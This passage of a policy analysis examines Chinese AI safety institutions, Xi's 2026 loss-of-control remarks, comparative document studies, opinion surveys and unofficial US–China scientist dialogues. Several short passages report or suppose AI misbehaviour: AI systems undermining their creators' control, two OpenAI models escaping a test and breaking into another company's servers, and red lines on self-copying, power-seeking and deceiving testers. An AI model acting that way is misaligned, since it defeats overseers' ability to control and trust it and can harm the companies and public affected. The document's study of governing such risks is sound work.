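Yao also gained access to at least one senior leader. Before the conference, he, Geoffrey Hinton and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Official accounts of the meeting mention safety but do not specify which risks the participants discussed.

CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. There, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had suggested in June that the commission might be CnAISDA's backer. Huo's appearance is consistent with that but does not prove it.

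The plenary's most concrete product was a revision of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The first five promises were unchanged. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentioned AI agents or robots and did not define the frontier risks. A new seventh promise committed companies to join international discussions of safety. The organisers also published 43 examples of how companies were keeping their promises, which Concordia AI found too general to reveal much about any one of them.

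Accounts differ on who signed. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17. After the conference, Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The organisers may have carried over the original names. Either way, DeepSeek's commitment to the revised text is doubtful. The article added that none of the Chinese signatories of an earlier international pledge, made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, had fulfilled it. Compliance by companies elsewhere was also patchy.

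The conference met the first half of the test better than the second, because safety was more prominent than before but the commitments were voluntary and vague. Afterwards, Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and that it had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale. Only months earlier, they had treated its launch as a victory for China's safety advocates.

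### Xi's speech in July 2026

A year later Xi gave the conference's keynote himself, for the first time in its nine-year history. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the four-day event. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, pointed out that Xi had used the term "loss of control" (失控), his first known reference to it as a risk of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that safety had usually come at the end of Chinese leaders' speeches on AI, or in a brief list of other topics. Xi gave it a prominent place and called for an early warning system.

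Arcesati thought his phrase might show a stronger worry about AI that behaves unpredictably, but she saw no clear sign that China's leaders shared the foreign concern with alignment. An essay in the Party's theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

The speech is the strongest evidence from any of these conferences that the topic had reached the top of the Party, but the concrete offers were about other things. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is based in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. No major Western democracy joined. It is meant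 mainly to spread AI skills and infrastructure, so it is not a substitute for a safety institute, and it may compete with CnAISDA for official attention.

Two visitors to the conference described very different impressions of Chinese safety work in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit. Paul Triolo argued that China was spreading the work among several bodies, as it often does with strategic technologies, so foreigners were perhaps asking the wrong question when they kept asking where its safety institute was. In his account, Shanghai AI Lab was building the technical tools for testing, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing worked out which risks to test for and how to fit the tests into international rules.

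Alvin Graylin heard from contacts close to Chinese regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. AI companies generally treated safety as following rules and gave little priority to loss of control. He expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI was more likely to succeed.

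These accounts are compatible because Triolo mainly described institutions that specialise in safety, while Graylin mainly described companies and regulators. Graylin also noticed that some safety institutions were becoming more interested in loss of control over AI. Together, the accounts suggest that CnAISDA's members had become more capable without gaining much authority over the companies that build the models. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affected what regulators approved. The lab also builds its own advanced models, so rivals might not want to share theirs with it.

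### Work with foreign institutes

CnAISDA's best-documented activity in 2026 was a closed evening session at the conference on 18 July. More than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They included delegation members from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's latest work on automated safety tests and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking as the three main risks. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards.

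This agenda was more technical than the one in Paris and closer to what a testing institute would want to discuss. But the account reports no joint test, shared data or agreement. It says only that CnAISDA will "further strengthen exchanges and cooperation" with institutes abroad.

British and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026 and agreed to deepen cooperation, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Diplomats chaired it, and the Chinese chair ran the foreign ministry's arms control department. Britain's agreement with Australia, by contrast, is between the two countries' safety institutes. The Australian Government (2026) published its details five days after the Beijing dialogue, while Australia's institute was still being set up. The institutes plan to share information about new AI abilities and risks,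 compare good testing practice and do joint research. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has a similar agreement with anyone.

The international network did not quickly admit China either. It still had ten members in July 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*), five months after CnAISDA's launch removed the most obvious formal reason for China's absence.

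Lack of money does not fully explain why CnAISDA has done so little. The US institute was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Access to models may matter more. In 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because it might help hackers, and published findings within six days. CnAISDA would be a more valuable partner if Chinese companies gave it, or one of its members, similar access.

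Some technical exchange has happened without any agreement between institutes. When Shanghai AI Lab tested models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, software that the British institute developed for such tests. Shared tools make results easier to compare, and using them does not require either government to recognise the other's institute.

Software cannot replace an official contact in an emergency. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments explored a system in September 2026 for alerting each other to AI incidents. CnAISDA's scientists could help Beijing understand a warning about a dangerous model, but the Cyberspace Administration or another government body would have to order a company to switch the model off.

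## Studies that compare American and Chinese documents and statements

A system for the American and Chinese governments to alert each other to AI incidents works only if they agree on which incidents are dangerous enough to report. Researchers have looked for such agreement by comparing American and Chinese texts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. It covers 44 government and company documents, which the researchers read in the original languages.

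### Forty-four documents, line by line

The eight researchers gathered the documents in April 2024 and finished analysing them that June. They found government documents through the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia AI's 2023 report. They also collected the technical papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had released with their models, along with similar papers and some white papers from Chinese companies. They left out international statements such as the Bletchley Declaration because they wanted to study what officials and companies write for domestic readers.

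The researchers labelled every passage that dealt with one of eight kinds of risk or thirteen approaches to governance. Most of the categories came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, but the researchers added one for "dangerous capabilities", which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion, and models that act on their own or copy themselves. This produced 430 labelled quotes.

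Two of the researchers then independently graded how well the American and Chinese quotes in each category matched, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if nearly all the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

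### Where extreme risks came out

Two risks had strong overlap: poor reliability and limited transparency, where users cannot find out how a system works or what went into a decision. Five risks had moderate overlap: lack of robustness, bias, models that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. Privacy had weak overlap.

Among governance approaches, overlap was strong on bringing different groups together to discuss AI and on using AI for safety, for example to spot cyberattacks. It was moderate on new rules and institutions, watermarking, model evaluations, adversarial testing, external audits, and licensing or registration. It was weak on risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability, pilot schemes, and limits on inputs such as data and computing power.

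Extreme risks therefore ranked below transparency and reliability, and the moderate grade for dangerous capabilities hides large differences. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap", although Chinese documents mentioned them less. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals but listed them under illegal content, near gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much more AI helped a weapons maker than the internet already did. The Chinese evidence also included the sentence on weapons that the drafters later removed from TC260-003.

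The researchers found some common ground on cyberattacks but little Chinese concern about persuasion. They found some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human control, but called these abilities "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S." Loss of control was thus one of the areas with less common ground in a category that had only a moderate amount overall.

A strong grade also means only that two sets of documents understand a subject in the same way. It doesn't measure how much their writers care about it. The American standards institute defines reliability as performing as required without failure, and Chinese documents use the word similarly, but few engineers anywhere would disagree with that definition. An agreement on frontier AI would probably need disclosure and perhaps limits on computing power, and both had weak overlap.

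Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that the areas of common ground are not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. They still recommended that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. They based this advice partly on what scientists had agreed in unofficial talks, so the documents alone do not support it. Their proposals for talks on product standards and watermarking follow more directly from the documents, but such talks would do little about extreme risks.

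### Who was compared with whom

The sample contained 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones. The number of quotes was more even, at 241 to 189, but the quotes came from very different kinds of authors.

| Source of the quotes | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 115 (48%) | 22 (12%) |
| Government and Party bodies | 82 (34%) | 161 (85%) |
| Legislature | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Others | 44 (18%) | 4 (2%) |

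The study largely compares the Biden administration with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Company white papers may reflect government thinking, as the researchers argue, but an overlap between the White House and Tencent is weaker evidence for diplomats than one between the two governments.

The American half of the study also became outdated. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, five months before the researchers presented the study at a conference. They expected some American policies to continue, including work on international standards and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing, but much of their evidence of American concern about dangerous capabilities came from that order.

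The study's account of China is also dated, but in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues cite its finding that Chinese labs knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. They then point to Shanghai AI Lab's later evaluations as a sign that practice was converging.

The study also lacks a formal measure of agreement between coders, so readers cannot tell whether a different team would have given the same grades. Such a measure is feasible. For *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), three safety researchers scored the similarity of two pairs of policy documents on fifteen topics, from 0 to 5. The three scores for a topic generally had a standard deviation of less than one point. However, all three researchers worked from the same prepared summaries, which probably made agreement easier, and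 none of the documents was Chinese. Language models that scored the same pairs differed from the researchers by one to two points on average, so replacing human coders with models would not yet have solved the problem.

The researchers used Concordia AI's 2023 report as a source list, which probably pointed them towards documents whose writers took safety seriously. The people they thank for comments include Concordia's Jason Zhou, Carnegie's Scott Singer, and Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who searched for a Chinese safety institute. Experts on this subject are few and often review one another's work, which helps catch factual mistakes but is less likely to catch shared assumptions.

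### Collections of worried statements

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, studied how experts in the two countries describe extreme risks from AI. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to choose more search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They preferred statements by officials and by scholars who advise them. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, but they did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are. They wrote that their approach was "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive".

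Wasil and Durgin found that Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, had compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested it might have been best never to discover uranium. They also found that Fang Binxing, who runs a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that came to defend their own "right to survive" could fight human beings. They concluded that experts in both countries were concerned about intelligence explosions and AI that escapes human control. They attributed existential fears to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars, a qualification that people citing the paper could easily omit.

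This study quotes four Chinese scholars by name, all drawn from one website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, which Concordia AI runs. Concordia helped supply the material for both this study and the one by Siddiqui and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, was more openly trying to persuade. In April 2026 it published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a three-page memo of eleven entries, which it presented as statements "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". In July MIRI issued a new version with twelve entries. It added Xi Jinping's warning about loss of control at that month's World AI Conference, and remarks by Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders,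 and dropped a passage from *The Economist* on the Third Plenum.

Seven of the twelve July entries record statements by Chinese leaders or official bodies, or declarations that China signed. The quoted words deal with people losing control of AI in only two of those, Xi's speech and Zhang Jun's 2023 address to the UN Security Council. Most of the others are general calls for cooperation or common rules, and one is Xi's agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Four of the twelve entries mention Zeng, so the list contains fewer separate voices than entries.

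Neither version includes anyone who disagrees. Both cite the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA to name the scientists who lead the association, but leave out its conclusion that the government probably supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Both also date CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, when the Carnegie paper came out, although the association debuted in February.

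### What a search for concern cannot count

A collection of statements from people in China who worry about losing control of AI is enough to refute the claim that no one there thinks about it, a belief that *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls "quite silly". It can also show that a particular person said something important. Xi's warning, for example, matters regardless of how many other officials agree with him.

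A list of statements by senior Chinese scientists who fear an AI catastrophe cannot show how common that fear is, because the search does not record how many scientists have not expressed it. Ten worried scientists would produce the same list whether they were ten out of twenty or ten out of two thousand. A longer list helps little, since the number of statements depends on how long someone searches and how much a few people talk.

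Readers easily generalize too much from articles about Chinese views on AI. One commenter on the forum version of *Survey*, a 2024 poll of Chinese students, was surprised that the students worried so little. Articles about safety institutes and "doomer opinions" had given the commenter the impression that Chinese academics feared AI more than Americans did. The commenter wondered about "updating too much on anecdotal evidence".

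A fairer test would be to choose the speakers before looking at their views. For example, a researcher could take every speech on AI by a Politburo member in one year, or a random sample of papers from Chinese AI conferences, and count how many mention loss of control and how many dismiss it.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 Chinese media items about four Western essays on very advanced AI, including "AI 2027" and an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Of these items, 85% took no position on the essay they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

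This editing left in the warnings about uncontrolled AI, which suggests that loss of control is a safer topic in China than the Party's own conduct. Duff concluded that tech-literate Chinese participants would probably come to dialogues already familiar with Western fears. That seems right, but a neutral summary shows familiarity rather than agreement. The sample also includes only outlets that covered the essays, so it cannot show how many ignored them.

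### How much a signature should change someone's mind

Even a genuine official statement may be weak evidence that a government is worried, because an unworried government might have made it too. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a government is worried about losing control of AI and that it is unworried but wants international status. A worried government would sign a declaration on AI risk with probability 0.9. An unworried one would sign with probability 0.7, because signing is cheap and gets it into the room. The government signs. The chance that it is worried is now

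0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%.

The observer's estimate of the chance that the government is really worried has risen only from 50% to 56%. Suppose instead that the government orders its leading company to delay a new model for six months until testers have checked whether it tries to evade control. The delay costs money and hurts prestige, so even a worried government might order it with a probability of only 0.4, and an unworried one with a probability of, say, 0.05. If the observer sees this happen, the estimate rises from 50% to about 89%.

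| What the observer sees | Probability if worried | Probability if unworried | Chance of worry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government signs | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| It refuses to sign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| It delays the model | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| It does not delay the model | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. With these numbers, a refusal to sign would have been more informative than a signature, and a government's failure to make a sacrifice is only mild evidence that it is not worried, because even worried governments often avoid sacrifices.

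If they were independent, seven signatures like the one above would raise the chance that China's leaders are worried from 50% to about 85%. But a government that signs one declaration for status will probably sign the next for the same reason, so the later ones add much less. Selection weakens the evidence further. China's government makes so many statements on AI that someone looking for seven favourable ones will almost certainly find them whether or not its leaders are worried, so finding them that way should barely change the estimate.

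The illustration leaves out the possibility that a government is worried and wants status at the same time, and its result depends on invented numbers. A reader who thinks an unworried government would sign with probability 0.3, for example, should be 75% confident that the government is worried. The illustration still shows that people who see Chinese statements as strong evidence of worry need to explain why an indifferent government would not have made them. They have a partial answer for Xi's use of the words "loss of control", because he had called for international cooperation on AI for years without using them.

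### Chinese opinion outside these samples

According to press reports from 2026, few people in China share the fears in these collections, though the reports and the collections partly concern different people. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026) reported high optimism among policymakers and the public. Chinese users encounter AI in robot taxis, shopping apps and medical chatbots, most leading models are free, and many people associate technology with the country's rise. Some parents told the paper that they trusted AI toys because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones.

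The same article reports that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes and that state media had compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites, so a lack of public pessimism may not mean that few people are worried. A reporter who finds few worried voices also has a selection problem, though this evidence about crashes and jobs does not prove that censors also suppress talk of rogue AI. The New York Times also noted growing caution in the government, including a warning by Xi to Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control".

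The September reports overlap more with MIRI's memo because they are about officials. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, described a new essay in which Chen Yixin, the state security minister, listed six principal risks from AI, including threats to the political regime's security. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI could help people tear society apart. The journalist Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible.

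Officials who think this way may sincerely want AI under control and still see little need for a treaty, because they trust the state's power to stop AI. These reports therefore weaken MIRI's claim that Chinese leaders want to coordinate, at least on slowing down, but they don't contradict its evidence that those leaders talk about control. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Matt Sheehan offered the further explanation that Americans judge every new development by whether it brings general intelligence closer. He said that safety advocates had long been drawn to their conclusion, unlike China's political leaders.

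The evidence on researchers is mixed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who had published AI research, whether or not they were worried about AI. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. This difference may depend on the wording, because on another question both the Asian and North American groups gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. Asia also includes far more than China, so greater concern among the Asian group would not necessarily mean greater concern in China.

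By contrast, participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about intelligence explosions. These were second-hand impressions from a few people, and some European researchers sounded just as sceptical. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies took general intelligence and self-improving AI more seriously than most observers believed, though he called himself an outlier. He said the companies expected to benefit from American work on alignment and security, which would let them pursue very advanced AI without doing much of that work themselves.

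Some Chinese researchers fear that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who had this fear and particularly distrusted Anthropic. Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming skills within a year and felt that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race". A search for Chinese concern about AI would find his post, but his remedy was cheap, open access to the most advanced models, which many people worried about loss of control would consider dangerous.

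Polls consistently show that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited by The New York Times, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that Chinese optimism in another survey series rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

Chinese respondents in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI, expressed both optimism and worry. They scored 5.24 out of 7 on a scale of AI's benefits and 4.56 on a scale of its risks, both above the midpoint. They agreed even more strongly, at 5.49, that machines must never decide over life and death without human control. According to an essay in Asterisk, the usual survey questions cannot separate enthusiasm from a fear of being left behind. Many Chinese learned from the mass layoffs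 of the 1990s to treat each new technology as the "last bus", and people who feel forced to adopt a technology may still tell a pollster that it is useful.

The poll most relevant to US–China talks covered students who may one day take part in them. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm. Seventeen percent agreed that it could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. In an earlier American poll with similar wording, 44% of adults called this threat at least somewhat likely. Misaligned AI came last when the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, as it had in an American survey.

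Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who are worried about AI, teach at Tsinghua, where students are more relaxed about it. The poll does not contradict Wasil and Durgin's quotes from senior scholars, but it suggests that those scholars are a poor guide to the opinions of the educated young people around them. The poll provides even less evidence about the leadership's views. One of the pollsters noted in a forum reply that the views of the Party and of citizens need not be closely related.

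Still, about 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Both answers match official policy, and the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have answered cautiously. If most meant what they said, support for working with Americans on AI safety does not depend on a fear of extinction. The danger they most often ranked first was surveillance and loss of privacy, so ordinary concerns may be enough to motivate that support.

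## Unofficial talks among scientists and former officials

Two long-running series of unofficial talks have let researchers ask Chinese scientists directly what they mean by terms such as "loss of control", rather than infer it from documents. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) gather mostly computer scientists who already worry about extreme risks, and the participants publish what they agree on. A dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University gathers national security specialists, who keep most of what they say private.

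### Five meetings and their statements

Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives the full statement. The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of ability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but did not say what the lines should be. Only four of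 the 19 signatories had posts at Chinese institutions.

The scientists drew the red lines at their second meeting, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted in Beijing in March 2024. This time 13 of the 24 signatories had Chinese affiliations, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research. On the second day the group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The account doesn't name the officials, who might have responded the same way even if they planned to ignore the proposal.

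IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice that September, proposed institutions to enforce such lines. It asked governments to set up authorities that would report AI incidents to one another and plan together for emergencies. Developers whose models exceeded "early-warning thresholds" would have to present a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the system was safe. The statement also called for new funds for verification research, so that states could eventually check one another's safety claims.

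The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for stricter testing, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who signed, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. Two other signatories worked at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and one of them, Wei Kai, directed its AI institute. Four months later CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority, so even Wei's signature evidently did not commit CAICT to the signatories' position.

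The April 2026 meeting in London focused more narrowly on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Large-Scale Harm to Society") reproduces the meeting's statement. The signatories expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted a legally binding agreement between governments and developers on the levels of cyber ability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They considered delays especially important for open models, which developers cannot recall after release. They also asked for research on how to filter dangerous biological information out of open models' training data, and for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

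The London statement mentions loss of control only in its last paragraph, as one of the future risks. The signatories also no longer asked for a third of research budgets. Their newer requests are more specific and closer to what governments already wanted, which may make them more useful to diplomats, but it is harder to tell from them whether the Chinese participants still feared losing control of AI.

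### Which red lines an outsider could check

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines and makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross them. An outside tester would find some of these lines much easier to check than others.

| Subject | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | What an outside tester could do |
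|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | Watch for copying in a closed test environment. Self-improvement inside a company is harder to see. |
| Power-seeking | "unduly increase its power and influence" | Very little without a definition of "unduly" |
| Weapons | "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | Compare people who have the model's help with people who do not |
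| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Let the model attack a mock network and estimate the damage |
| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross the other lines | Very little, because a model that deceived testers well would appear safe |

The lines on copying, weapons and cyberattacks concern what a system can do, so testers with access to the model can check them at least roughly. But the statement sets no thresholds. Two OpenAI models came close to the line on cyberattacks in 2026, when they escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, but the statement gives no figure for a "serious" loss and names nobody to rule on such a case.

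Access to the models is a bigger obstacle. Many leading Chinese models are open, so an American tester can download one and test it thoroughly. A Chinese tester cannot do that with a closed American model, and neither can examine a model that a company keeps for its own use.

The signatories proposed that each government register powerful models and large training runs, that international auditors check each country's rules, and that countries with inadequate rules lose access to global markets. Governments would have to trust one another a good deal before agreeing to this, and the red lines were meant to help build that trust.

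### Who organised and paid for IDAIS

The organiser is the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the Ditchley meeting. It started inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research group whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, later joined its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Local partners co-hosted the meetings. The partners in Shanghai were Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both founding members of CnAISDA, an association that presents itself as China's AI safety institute.

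Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy, according to Good Ventures. That is slightly more than it recommended for Matt Sheehan's project at Carnegie. The same American funder therefore supported both a leading analyst of Chinese AI policy and the best-known series of talks with Chinese scientists, IDAIS. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for IDAIS. The grant entries do not show what any meeting cost or how much the Chinese hosts contributed.

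### Seven years of private talks on military AI

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019. Its early leaders were Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) described its subject as military systems that use AI. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, later led the American delegation. The Berggruen Institute and Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation paid for the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Berggruen also co-hosted IDAIS in Venice. By June 2026 the two delegations had met 14 times.

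Several participants explained how the dialogue works in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the participants kept a low profile at first so they could speak more freely. Before the early rounds, each delegation wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most valuable exchanges. He argued that if each country believes the other does not understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. The participants learned from the memos that their counterparts did understand the dangers. It is unknown whether the two defence ministries learned the same thing.

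The delegations also played war games designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. In a typical scenario, a military AI system made a mistake that could start or widen a war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell whether the system was American or Chinese, and at in-person meetings she put both nationalities on the same team. The two delegations sometimes took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed which dangers worried it most.

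A joint glossary, published in August 2024, had a similar purpose. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", its members wanted to agree on a definition and also to learn why they understood the phrase differently. Researchers try to do much the same with *anquan*, but the group's members could ask each other what they meant.

The talks also exposed a disagreement about artificial general intelligence, which matters to anyone looking for shared fears. Ryan Hass, who moderated the event, noticed that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or even whether, it would arrive. Dong offered a philosophical explanation, that Chinese tradition treats intelligence as endless learning from experience, and a practical one, that Chinese companies concentrate on applications. The practical explanation fits the government's "AI Plus" plan and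 relies on fewer assumptions about national character.

R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, took part in the dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said it rests on "mutual interest" and not on trust, and that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He said officials rely on outsiders because they have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study. He did not name any policy that either government had taken from the talks. His Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, thought the talks had built understanding and trust among the experts, but acknowledged that political tension had limited their progress.

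A 2024 article in China-US Focus criticised unofficial AI talks for including mostly foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. IDAIS does not have this problem, but it has fewer members who know how a defence ministry makes decisions. Its organisers' accounts also describe meetings with Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but none with American officials.

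Private talks can still produce a public document. At talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025, American and Chinese participants spoke off the record and then issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

### When analysts are also conveners

Some people who study Chinese views on AI safety, including Scott Singer, also organise or attend unofficial talks. Dan Baer, Singer's colleague on Carnegie's China AI Initiative, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum also signed the Shanghai statement. Siddiqui was the lead author of the study that compared 44 American and Chinese documents.

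Unofficial talks let analysts meet people who would not answer an email from a stranger and test their interpretations on someone who knows the Chinese system from inside. In 2026, American researchers took a method for spotting early signs of loss of control over AI, adapted from intelligence work, to conferences in Shanghai and Beijing. According to *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, they also discussed it over meals and in private meetings. Such conversations can quickly show whether Chinese experts find an idea strange, obvious or politically impossible.

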